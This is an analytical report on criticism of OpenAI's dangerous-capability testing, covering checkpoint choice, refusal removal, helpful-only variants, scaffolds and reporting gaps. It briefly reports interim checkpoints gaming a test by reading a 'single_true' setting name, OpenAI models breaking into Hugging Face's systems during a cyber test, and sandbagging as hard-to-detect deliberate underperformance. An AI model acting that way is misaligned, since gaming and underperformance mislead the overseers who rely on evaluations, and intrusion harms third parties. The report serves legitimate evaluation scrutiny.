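# Criticism of how OpenAI draws out its models' abilities in dangerous-capability tests

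## How OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI tests its most capable AI models for abilities that could help cause a catastrophe, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human help. It then decides whether each model is dangerous enough to require added protections. OpenAI chooses the tests, runs most of them and interprets the scores. Critics, including the researcher who used to lead this testing, say the results have understated what the models could do. They say OpenAI tested unfinished versions, did too little to stop the models from refusing dangerous questions, seldom gave them extra training for the dangerous task, and equipped them with weak tools.

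OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the rules for testing and for acting on the results. In version 1, OpenAI (2023) graded each risk on four levels, from low to critical. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), replaced it in April 2025 and keeps only the top two levels, High and Critical, because the lower ones had played no part in how the company worked. The policy concerns harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research, including research that makes the system itself more capable. OpenAI later added a separate governance document (2026) for its legal duties in California and the European Union, but the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

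### What a test looks like

A dangerous-capability test gives a model a task that represents one part of a dangerous project. Testers score the model on a skill that someone would need to build a weapon, rather than having it build one, and often compare its score with human experts' scores.

ProtocolQA Open-Ended, a biology test, is typical. Each of its 108 questions describes a published laboratory procedure with a serious error, along with the failed result, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI reasons that hands-on laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting failed experiments, is one of the main things a novice lacks. To find out what a good score would be, the company gave the questions to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. It uses the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, 54%, as its threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)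 gives a score of 41.36% for Astra, a model the company released in September 2026. A system card is the report OpenAI publishes with a model, describing its safety tests and their results.

The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025), which covers two earlier OpenAI models, describes a cybersecurity test called the Cyber Range. OpenAI built an imitation of a small online retailer's network and gave the model access to one machine. The model had to find a server that didn't require a login, take the administrator's password from it, use that password to get into the web shop, plant a program there, and then steal sensitive files from cloud storage. Each step used a known hacking technique, and the difficulty lay in finding the weaknesses and putting the steps in the right order. The model worked on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with common attack tools, and could run commands much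 as a person would.

OpenAI ran this scenario 30 times in each of three set-ups: with the goal alone, with a rough plan, and with part of the solution already coded. Both o3 and o4-mini succeeded fairly reliably when given the partial code, but neither succeeded with the goal alone or with the plan. OpenAI cited these failures when it ruled that the models were below the High threshold for cybersecurity. It also cited their results on "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player must hack a program to recover a hidden piece of text. Given 12 attempts at each puzzle, o3 solved 59% of the professional-level ones, but OpenAI judged this insufficient to reach the threshold.

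### From test to ruling

Under version 2, every model the policy covers first goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. OpenAI explained that it releases models too often to run a slow human study on each one. Each automated test has an indicative threshold, such as the 54% on ProtocolQA. OpenAI sets this score in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a danger level.

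The second kind of evidence is the deep dive, which can be an attack exercise by human experts, a laboratory study with real participants, or an assessment by an outside organization. In an expert-led deep dive on Astra, OpenAI's security staff told the model to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the build it had attacked turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It developed a working attack on the operating system in less than 12 hours.

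Staff compile the automated results, with any notes on how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report. This goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as a team of safety leaders from across the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. It considers how sound the tests were as well as whether the results reached an indicative threshold.

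If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may end its assessment without a deep dive. So if a badly run test produces a low score, the deep dive that might have revealed the problem may never happen.

The group advises OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership makes the final decision and may do so without the group's participation. It also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. Outside experts contribute when OpenAI asks them to. Under version 1, a dedicated Preparedness team was responsible for the groundwork. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded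 that team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

The tests lead to a threshold ruling, which is OpenAI's decision that a model has, has not, or may have reached a threshold. The "may have" cases are common enough to matter. Astra scored above the line on three of four biology tests for the High threshold after OpenAI allowed for refusals. OpenAI suspected that two of those three tests had become too easy to be informative. It treated Astra as High as a precaution and said that laboratory studies might change its decision. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said that the company could not rule out the Critical level. By September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had decided that Astra met that level, the first of its models to do so.

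### What High and Critical mean

In general terms, a High model makes existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, while a Critical model opens a route that has no ready precedent. The specific definitions in version 2 are these:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, once connected to laboratory equipment, completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
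| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for, and use of, flaws that matter in practice | Finds previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a high-level goal alone |
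| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, as shown by a superhuman research agent, or by a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |

A High ruling in any of the three areas requires OpenAI to use security controls of a set standard to protect the model against theft and tampering. For self-improvement, this is the only requirement. For biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring for dangerous requests, and limiting who gets access. For cybersecurity, before using the model widely inside the company, OpenAI must also have safeguards against the model itself taking harmful actions that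 no one asked for.

The written requirements are much stricter at the Critical level. OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Version 2 commits OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough at this level. In April 2025 it had not specified any, and it expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical.

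On August 18, eleven days after flagging its model Astra, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as a rewrite already in progress. OpenAI paused work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements and continued other work under tighter controls. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold until August 28. Some of these measures were a response to a separate incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI then judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and released the model on September 3.

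A ruling can cause delays and require more computing power. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. Because OpenAI bears these burdens and also does the measuring, outsiders have a reason to care how carefully it measures, even if they assume good faith.

Version 2 also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the rewrite split AI safety and security experts, several of whom commended OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

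### Elicitation, and where the critics come in

Capability elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task during a test. It matters because a test shows what a model did under the testers' conditions, while a ruling concerns what other people could make the model do, and those people may have more patience, better tools and no interest in the testers' conditions. Under-elicitation is testing in a way that leaves a model scoring below what it could achieve. The elicitation gap is the difference between the test score and the score that a capable, determined user could get. Astra's results on 60 biology questions show how much conditions can change a score. Astra scored 63.33%, well below the indicative threshold of 80%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions in full. When OpenAI counted every such response as correct, the score became 90%. The first score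 leaves out any correct answers Astra could have given but refused to, and the second probably includes some questions it would have got wrong.

In Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to tests that approximate what the attackers it has in mind could get out of a model. The tests are meant to use the model's highest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available supporting software. Critics question whether OpenAI has met this commitment.

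This report cites three critics throughout. Steven Adler is an AI researcher who previously led dangerous-capability testing for OpenAI and now writes a newsletter on managing advanced AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz also writes a newsletter. In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a close reading of version 2, he rejected the company's argument for no longer tracking models' power to persuade people. Zach Stein-Perlman writes AI Lab Watch. In his post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he pointed out that the policy does not say how OpenAI would respond to Critical models or discuss the details of the tests.

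Their complaints, and those of other critics, attach to different steps of a test. A well-elicited test has seven:

1. Choose the version. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at various points in its training, and the copy they test should be at least as capable as the one they release. The charge is that OpenAI tested unfinished checkpoints.
2. Remove refusals. A model that declines to answer tells the testers little about what it knows, so they need a refusal-free variant, often called "helpful-only". They also need to watch for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. Critics say OpenAI did too little here.
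3. Fine-tune. Task-specific fine-tuning is extra training that makes the model as good as possible at the one dangerous task before the test. OpenAI seldom did it, critics say, although it had promised to in version 1, a promise it narrowed in version 2.
4. Build the scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. OpenAI's later documents call this a harness. The complaint is that the company's scaffolds were weaker than those a serious attacker would build.
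5. Set the test budget: how many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), how much time and how many attempts the model gets. A tight budget can make a capable model look incapable, and critics doubt that OpenAI's budgets matched what a determined user would spend.
6. Rule on the threshold. Critics object when OpenAI treats a low score as evidence that a model is safe, given that the score may only be a floor.
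7. Report the results. Outsiders can judge a ruling only if they know how the testers carried out the earlier steps, and critics say the system cards often leave that out.

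## Choosing which version of the model to test

Developers build a model in stages, and its abilities change at each one. In pretraining, the model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Post-training then makes it usable by training it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. Reasoning models also go through long runs of reinforcement learning, in which, according to OpenAI, they learn to try different strategies and recognize their mistakes. A checkpoint saved late in post-training may still differ noticeably from the model that customers get.

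For a plain quiz the difference may not matter much, since the model already has the knowledge. But many dangerous-capability tests require long chains of actions, which a model can fail through simple errors. In the Cyber Range test, a model has to send commands through an encrypted connection to another machine, read the output, and stay on its objective throughout. It can have all the hacking knowledge the scenario requires and still fail because it garbles the commands or wanders off. OpenAI gave roughly this explanation for why o3 and o4-mini did better on the range than older models. They were better at using tools and following instructions, so they stayed on the objective and got complex commands right. Even when OpenAI gave the older models the partial solution, they didn't always read it properly.

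That comparison is between different models, so it doesn't directly measure the difference between two checkpoints of the same model. But instruction-following and tool use come from post-training, which a late checkpoint hasn't finished. A tester who uses such a checkpoint risks concluding that the model lacks an ability when it is only bad at following instructions or using tools.

The obvious remedy is to test the exact version the company releases, but that version may exist for only a short time before launch, and the most informative tests are slow. The model can also change after release. In the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI warned that the scores of the model in use might vary slightly with system updates and the final parameters. The practical question is therefore how much the tested version can differ from the released one before its scores are of little use for judging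 the released one.

### The o1 dispute

OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, in December 2024, after an earlier version called o1-preview. Readers of the system card noticed that o1 did no better than o1-preview on a number of OpenAI's own tests, and did worse on some. Dylan Patel, an analyst who covers chips and AI, posted that o1 was worse than the preview "in many ways". He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too far or cut its thinking time to make it more usable.

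An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon gave a different explanation, saying that some of the benchmarks hadn't been run on the release version. The released o1, Roon wrote, "should be better than the checkpoint" behind the machine-learning engineering scores. In another thread, Roon said that the dangerous-capability tests had used an earlier checkpoint "that does not follow instructions as well", and that the released o1 beat the preview in every way that mattered. Another user asked why OpenAI didn't rerun the tests on the current version and revise the system card. Roon replied that progress was so rapid that the company now had to write more system cards, and that the tests were meant more to certify that a model isn't dangerous than to show off its capabilities.

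Most of this exchange survives in Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024), which is also the fullest statement of the complaint. Mowshowitz had written a first draft before learning about the checkpoint, and he left parts of it in. They show how the results looked to someone who took them to be o1's:

- **Model autonomy.** The charts had essentially no improvement over o1-preview. Mowshowitz refused to believe it, partly because METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, had found o1 about level with people given two hours per task.
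- **Cybersecurity.** The scores were low enough that he first put them down to serious flaws in the method.
- **Radiological and nuclear threats.** There was again essentially no gain over the preview, which made no sense to him.
- **Persuasion.** There was a small gain, and he found this one plausible, because persuasion didn't play to o1's strengths.
- **Chemical and biological threats.** Scores jumped on questions about acquisition, one of the stages of creating a biological threat. He learned little from the rest.

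Once he knew about the checkpoint, "a lot of things suddenly made sense". He concluded that, apart from the reports by outside testers, OpenAI had not published a proper system card for o1. It had labeled results from a weaker version as o1's and released them alongside o1, although the tests were meant to check o1 for dangerous abilities before release. On December 11 he sent OpenAI a draft and asked which parts of the card reflected the full o1 and how the company would handle this in future. By the afternoon of December 13 he had received no substantive answer.

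Mowshowitz's conclusion goes somewhat further than his evidence. He treats nearly every number in the card as coming from the older version, including the scores for refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Roon, an OpenAI employee, mentioned only "some" benchmarks and the preparedness tests, and he was posting informally, not speaking for the company. The narrower charge is still serious. According to Roon, the tests used to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release were run on a version that was worse at following instructions.

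Roon's point about certification strengthens the case for testing the final version. Testing a weaker version in order to advertise a model undersells the product and hurts the company, but doing so to certify that the model isn't dangerous may give unwarranted reassurance about the version that is released.

The error probably made little difference in this case. OpenAI rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and low for cybersecurity and autonomy. Mowshowitz thought o1 might really belong at medium in more areas, but he would have been surprised if it had turned out to be high. Version 1 of the Preparedness Framework allowed OpenAI to release models rated medium or below once safeguards were in place, so additional medium ratings would not have stopped the launch. He worried that the same combination of mistakes could later lead OpenAI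 to rate a model medium when it was really high.

Outsiders knew even less about o1 pro, a mode that used more computing power on each answer. Mowshowitz found no sign that OpenAI's published dangerous-capability results covered it, and he couldn't tell from the card whether METR had had access to it. His letter to OpenAI also asked about o1 pro. A mode like this raises the version problem even if the underlying model is identical, because a user who can pay for more computing power per answer may get results that a test of the ordinary mode would miss.

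### Days instead of months

In April 2025, just before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut both the time and the resources it spent on safety testing. The story was based on the accounts of eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Chivers (2025) summarized the change in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* as a cut from months to days. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, released in 2023. They now sometimes had less than a week, which one current tester called "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* (2025).

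Windows Central reported that, according to a person with knowledge of the testing, testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months. A one-week test would have ended long before then.

A former technical employee said it was bad practice for OpenAI to test intermediate versions of its models, called checkpoints, and then continue developing them, The Decoder reported in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* (2025). OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It also defended the time it spent on testing by citing efficiency gains from automation, and Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

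The reply about automation is partly reasonable. A computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, so that kind of testing doesn't need six months. The reply is weaker for work that depends on people noticing something unexpected and following it up. It is unclear whether automated tests would have caught what GPT-4's testers found in their third month, because the reporting has no detail on how they found it.

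OpenAI's own documents confirm that at least one outside tester, METR, had its testing time measured in days. METR had GPT-4.5 for 7 days, according to the GPT-4.5 card, and spent 15 days on o3 and o4-mini together, according to the o3 card. Both times it tested earlier checkpoints. METR described its GPT-4.5 work as quick experiments, run with a scaffold tuned for o1.

The reply about checkpoints is harder to reconcile with the record. The tested and released versions of some models may well be "nearly identical", but four months earlier Roon had described the released version of o1 as better than the tested one at following instructions, which matters in long tasks. Perhaps OpenAI had since changed its practice, or perhaps it counts a gain in instruction-following as a small difference. A developer can truthfully call two checkpoints nearly identical because they share almost all their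 training, even though their scores on a twenty-step hacking task may differ widely.

The former employee's complaint and the current tester's are hard to resolve together unless OpenAI delays the launch. If a company tests only the final version, testers have only the time between the end of training and the launch date. Testing an earlier checkpoint is one way to give them more time. People who worked on GPT-4o in 2024 did not think a delay was likely. One of them said that OpenAI had planned the launch party "before knowing if it was safe to launch", according to Windows Central.

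### When an earlier version is good enough

Zach Stein-Perlman, otherwise a persistent critic of OpenAI's testing, argued when writing about the GPT-4o reports that a company doesn't have to test the final model if it has tested a recent version and left a large enough safety buffer. Suppose a model must score at least 80 on some test to be dangerous, a checkpoint scores 20, and the remaining training has never been known to add more than 10 points. The final version would then probably score no more than 30, so testing it would add almost no useful information.

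Stein-Perlman attached a condition that OpenAI did not obviously meet. Anthropic had written a buffer into its safety policy, so it did not need to test each final model. Version 1 of OpenAI's policy seemed to him to lack this flexibility. OpenAI had promised to evaluate all its frontier models, including at every doubling of effective computing power during training, and to release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards in place, a plan that relied on testing the model being released. He later added that the wording might be looser than he had first thought, and that the point was mostly moot for GPT-4o because OpenAI said it had evaluated GPT-4o itself.

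In the discussion that followed, one person objected that even if the buffer argument works in theory, testing the final model directly is worthwhile because the result takes less reasoning to trust. Someone asked whether evaluators would do better with plenty of time on a model 90% of the way through training than with a rushed look at the finished one. That depends on which 10% is missing. Two versions with the same post-training and slightly different amounts of pretraining will behave much alike, but a real checkpoint might be missing something like the last 30% of its post-training, which could matter a good deal.

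To defend testing an earlier version of the model, OpenAI has to show how far below the danger threshold that version scored and how much scores typically change between a similar checkpoint and release. It would also help if the test were broad enough to cover any new route to danger that late training might open up.

By the first standard, GPT-4.5 had a wide safety margin in cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that, with 12 attempts per puzzle, it solved 53% of the high-school-level hacking puzzles, 16% of the college-level ones and 2% of the professional ones. A few weeks of refinement seems very unlikely to make the model capable of serious hacking.

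The defense was much weaker in biology for o3, two months later. OpenAI wrote that several of its tests put its models "on the cusp" of the High threshold. On ProtocolQA, the laboratory-troubleshooting test, a refusal-free o3 with web browsing beat the median expert's 42% but fell short of the 54% line. A company that says its models are nearly at the threshold can't also rely on a large margin to excuse testing an earlier version, and the final model most needs its own test when it is that close.

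Astra, released in September 2026, shows what better evidence could look like. For the Critical level in biology, OpenAI adopted a new set of four prediction tests and set an indicative threshold for each. On three of them it gave scores for two versions of the model:

| Test | Astra | Refusal-free variant | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which altered virus shells will package successfully | 0.528 | not given | 0.600 |
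| How single changes affect a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as a bacterial virus and its host's DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Each row has its own scale, so scores can only be compared within a row. On the human protein, the two versions differ by 0.05, and the better one is 0.20 short of the threshold. On coronavirus entry, the difference is 0.03 and the shortfall is 0.30. In the last row, they are 0.55 and 3.18. If late training moved these scores about as much as removing refusals did, the choice of checkpoint could not have changed the result on any of the three. The first row is closer, with a shortfall of 0.072, and has no second version to compare.

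These two versions, however, differ in whether they refuse, not in how much post-training they have had, so the table only hints at the size of the relevant drift. OpenAI may also change the thresholds, which makes a margin measured from them less informative than it looks. The company calls them preliminary and says they were difficult to set. For the last three, it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

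The margin below a threshold can also disappear quickly. On a test of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI said was below its indicative threshold for High in AI self-improvement. Eleven weeks later the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and classified it as High in that area, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The successor is a new model, not a later checkpoint of the old one. Still, a margin may be gone by the next release, so OpenAI would have to demonstrate it each time.

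Testing a weaker version of a model casts doubt only on rulings that the model has *not* reached a level. OpenAI ruled that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, which is the highest level, so that ruling stands even if OpenAI tested a slightly weaker version.

### Which versions OpenAI tested in 2025 and 2026

Two months after Mowshowitz's complaint, OpenAI was more explicit about which versions it had tested. It said it had run its automated preparedness tests on GPT-4.5 throughout training and on early post-trained checkpoints, then done a final automated sweep on the launched model. In April 2025, OpenAI described nearly the same procedure for o3 and o4-mini, testing intermediate checkpoints first and then running a final sweep on the "launch candidates". It also labeled some individual results as coming from the launch candidates. Outside assessors of o3 received both early checkpoints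 and the final candidates, although OpenAI's summary of METR's work mentions only the early checkpoints.

This arrangement is sensible and answers a good part of the o1 complaint. Slow work can start early, and a quick check at the end should catch any large jump. The GPT-4.5 card also came out in February, so OpenAI had already said publicly that it tested the launched version of at least one model when the Financial Times published the former employee's objection. OpenAI could have made its reply much stronger by publishing the checkpoint scores next to the scores from the final sweep, so that readers could see whether the two are nearly identical.

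A final sweep is limited because it covers only automated tests. An expert who spent two weeks learning how to get the best out of an earlier checkpoint doesn't get to repeat that work on the launch candidate. If late training improved the model's use of tools, experts are the people most likely to notice what it can now do.

By September 2026, OpenAI was explaining less about which versions of a model it tested. Its 2025 cards described the checkpoints and the final sweep, then had a sentence about scaffolding and prompting. The Astra card opens its capability assessment with a close match of that sentence but leaves out the description before it. OpenAI may well have kept the procedure, but a reader can't confirm that from the assessment. The card does contain signs that testing during training continued. On one protein-binding test, some interim checkpoints worked out that exactly one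 of five candidates was correct from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included the words "single_true". OpenAI spotted this in the models' transcripts, and it contributed to the decision to retire the test. Testing early versions is useful for finding such flaws, as long as the final version is tested too.

Outside testers of Astra also worked on pre-release versions, and some were short of time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested pre-release checkpoints along with two versions with safeguards switched on. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how easily overseers could monitor Astra's reasoning. It said limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis, and it could not complete its tests of Astra acting as an agent.

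Going by OpenAI's own description, its practice improved after o1. The evidence that the improvement lasted is weaker, because OpenAI said less about the practice in 2026 than in 2025.

The timeline is clearer for the newest case, mostly because of SecureBio, the outside tester. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio says it received access on October 26 and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated launch-candidate configurations on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. Testing lasted 18 days, including a week on the configurations closest to release.

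The update changed the results of a SecureBio test that asks a model to help get dangerous genetic sequences past DNA suppliers' screening. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request, but the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused them all. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. On a test of virology knowledge, the four variants SecureBio assessed all scored between about 59% and 62%.

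SecureBio describes these variants as the same underlying checkpoint with different safeguards, so comparing them shows the effect of one kind of late change. With that change, the model went from refusing almost no requests to refusing all of them within days, but its knowledge score hardly moved. A tester could reasonably use a slightly old version for a knowledge quiz, but would be badly misled by one when checking refusals. Long tasks with tools, on which o1's tested checkpoint looked so weak, fall somewhere between the two, and a published comparison of checkpoint and release would be most useful for them.

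## Getting the model to answer: refusals and deliberate underperformance

OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and dangerous-capability tests consist largely of such requests. A model that refuses a question gets no marks for it, just like a model that doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 60 of the other 70 correctly. It scores 60%, although it correctly answered about 86% of the questions it attempted. If the danger threshold is 80%, the model stays below it only because it refused.

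The 86% is itself a guess at the model's ability, because it assumes the model would have done equally well on the 30 questions it refused. Those are probably the most dangerous-looking questions in the set, and they could be harder or easier than the rest. A cautious tester can instead count every refusal as a correct answer, which gives 90%, the highest score the model could have achieved by answering everything.

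SecureBio leaves refused questions out when it reports scores, which corresponds to the 86%. OpenAI counts them as correct, and its results for Astra on the four biology tests for the High threshold show how much this can matter:

| Test | Score as marked | Refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Fixing published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
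| Hands-on know-how, multiple choice | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Fixing unpublished procedures | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The adjustment changed Astra's result from a fail to a pass only on the third test. The gap between the two scores there implies that Astra refused, or only partly answered, 16 of the 60 questions and got 38 of the other 44 right. That is again about 86%, so it would also have passed under SecureBio's method. On ProtocolQA, Astra is almost nine points short even when every refusal is given credit, so refusals can't explain that low score.

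This method works only if the tester recognizes the refusals. OpenAI looks for them with detectors it calls probes. A flat "I can't help with that" is easy to spot, but models increasingly give a safe, general answer and leave out the practical detail. SecureBio saw this in GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released in April 2026, which answered high-risk prompts with brief, high-level direction. A grader could easily mistake such an answer for ignorance. If the probes also miss it, the supposed upper limit on the score is too low.

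Counting refusals as successes also makes little sense for long tasks. If a model refuses at the third step of a twenty-step attack, the tester would have to credit it with breaking into the whole network. Excluding the attempt instead would waste it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a high refusal rate limited SecureBio's analysis of one set of multi-step biology tasks. Tests like these need a model that doesn't refuse.

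### Removing the refusals

Two kinds of protection can block an answer: a filter outside the model that checks requests and replies, and the model's own trained tendency to refuse. The developer can switch off the filter. OpenAI had done that for SecureBio's GPT-5.5 tests, but the model still refused because of its training.

A developer can remove refusals by going back to a checkpoint from before the refusal training and completing the rest of the post-training without it. This should produce a model that rarely refuses, but that model may differ from the released one in other ways. It takes less work to train the finished model further on examples of dangerous requests followed by full answers.

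After only a small amount of such training, the model may drop its stock refusal phrases but still leave out the important step, or it may answer on the topics in the examples and keep refusing on others. Poorly done training can also make the model less capable, so that it answers every question but gets more of them wrong. Testers therefore need to know how often the variant still refuses on the actual test, and whether it does as well as the released model on harmless tasks.

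OpenAI's results for o3 happen to include a check of the second kind. The refusal-free o3 scored 71% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. OpenAI described that result as state-of-the-art, so removing the refusals evidently hadn't made the model a poor programmer. The evidence for Astra is more mixed, since its refusal-free variant did slightly better than the ordinary model on two of the Critical-level biology tests and slightly worse on the one about a human protein. For the protein test, OpenAI put the better of the two scores in its results table, a sensible precaution in case the variant had lost some skill.

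Strong elicitation has its own risks. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported that OpenAI deliberately reduced its models' safeguards for the July 2026 cyber tests that led to the security incident at Hugging Face.

### From "pre-mitigation" to "helpful-only"

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it would test a version of the model with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals", and that this might require a separate variant. OpenAI didn't specify what rate counts as "negligible".

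For the o1 generation, OpenAI used the label "pre-mitigation". The o3 card mentions one such version of o1-preview, which OpenAI used to grade other models' answers to biology questions. One critic objected that the model OpenAI called unmitigated had already been through a first round of mitigation. It lacked only the fixes OpenAI made after red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) had exposed holes in that round. In the critic's view, a truly unmitigated test would assume that someone had stolen the model and could try any number of jailbreaks, retrain it, or alter its internal workings to suppress refusals.

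The objection to the label "pre-mitigation" is fair, because it describes a stage in development, and a model at that stage may already have learned to refuse many requests. Testers can check whether a model is "helpful-only", since that term describes how the model should behave. But the "pre-mitigation" label alone doesn't show how many refusals affected the o1-era scores, so the criticism shows more clearly that evidence is missing than that those scores were too low.

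By April 2025 OpenAI was using the newer term. It said that its methods for o3 and o4-mini included "custom post-training" to create a helpful-only model, without specifying which of the two routes it took or how far it went. The results show that the training had a large effect. One test used long written questions about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to release. The launch candidates consistently refused every operational planning step. The helpful-only versions of both models scored above 20% in every category, and OpenAI concluded that they seemed able to bring together relevant information on all five stages, which testing the launch candidates alone would not have shown.

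Models sometimes failed for reasons other than refusals. OpenAI ran the Cyber Range hacking scenario with and without refusals, and no version of o3 or o4-mini could complete it when given only the goal. Refusals therefore do little to explain the result on that test, and anyone who thinks the score was too low has to attribute it to the model's tools or the number of attempts.

A year later, in the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI's usual sentence about elicitation methods listed only scaffolding and prompting, and no longer mentioned custom post-training. But OpenAI was still making less restricted versions and giving them to government testers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had one for biology and cybersecurity, and the UK AI Security Institute had one for cybersecurity. OpenAI described each as a checkpoint "with reduced refusals", which is weaker than version 2's "negligible".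 When CAISI's experts probed GPT-5.5's hacking skills, they used the launch version and switched to the less restricted one when the model refused. This is practical, but an expert who gets a vague answer instead of a refusal may not realize they should switch.

In September 2026, OpenAI used different methods for Astra's two sets of biology tests. It adjusted the ordinary model's scores for refusals on the High-level tests, but reported results from a helpful-only model on the Critical-level tests, explaining that it had intentionally trained Astra to refuse in many of those areas.

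The High-level tests don't meet version 2's standard if it is read literally. Astra refused or sidestepped more than a quarter of the questions on hands-on know-how, and OpenAI said it refused notably more on some of these tests than earlier models had. But the adjustment serves the standard's purpose reasonably well. On short questions it is stricter than testing a helpful-only model, since it gives Astra credit for refused questions it might have got wrong. OpenAI also treated Astra as High in biology, so the refusals didn't lead to a more lenient ruling.

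More seriously, OpenAI reports biology scores for the helpful-only versions of o3 and Astra but not how often those models still refused, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the refusal rate was negligible. Yet in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), OpenAI asks outside evaluators to report how many samples were compromised by refusals.

Anthropic reported more thorough testing for Claude Opus 4.6. It tested several helpful-only snapshots from different points in training, several snapshots that had gone through safety training, and the final release candidate. On tests with long tasks, it ran each snapshot more than once. Using several helpful-only snapshots lets testers see how dangerous abilities develop during training without refusals distorting the results, and makes them less likely to be misled by one variant that turned out badly. OpenAI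 referred to a single new helpful-only model in its Critical-level tests of Astra. But a model labeled "helpful-only" can still refuse occasionally, so Anthropic's account would also be more convincing with a refusal rate for each snapshot.

### When a model might hold back

Refusals are visible in the transcript, but a sandbagging model's deliberate wrong answers look like any other mistakes, so evaluators have no obvious way to count them and correct the score.

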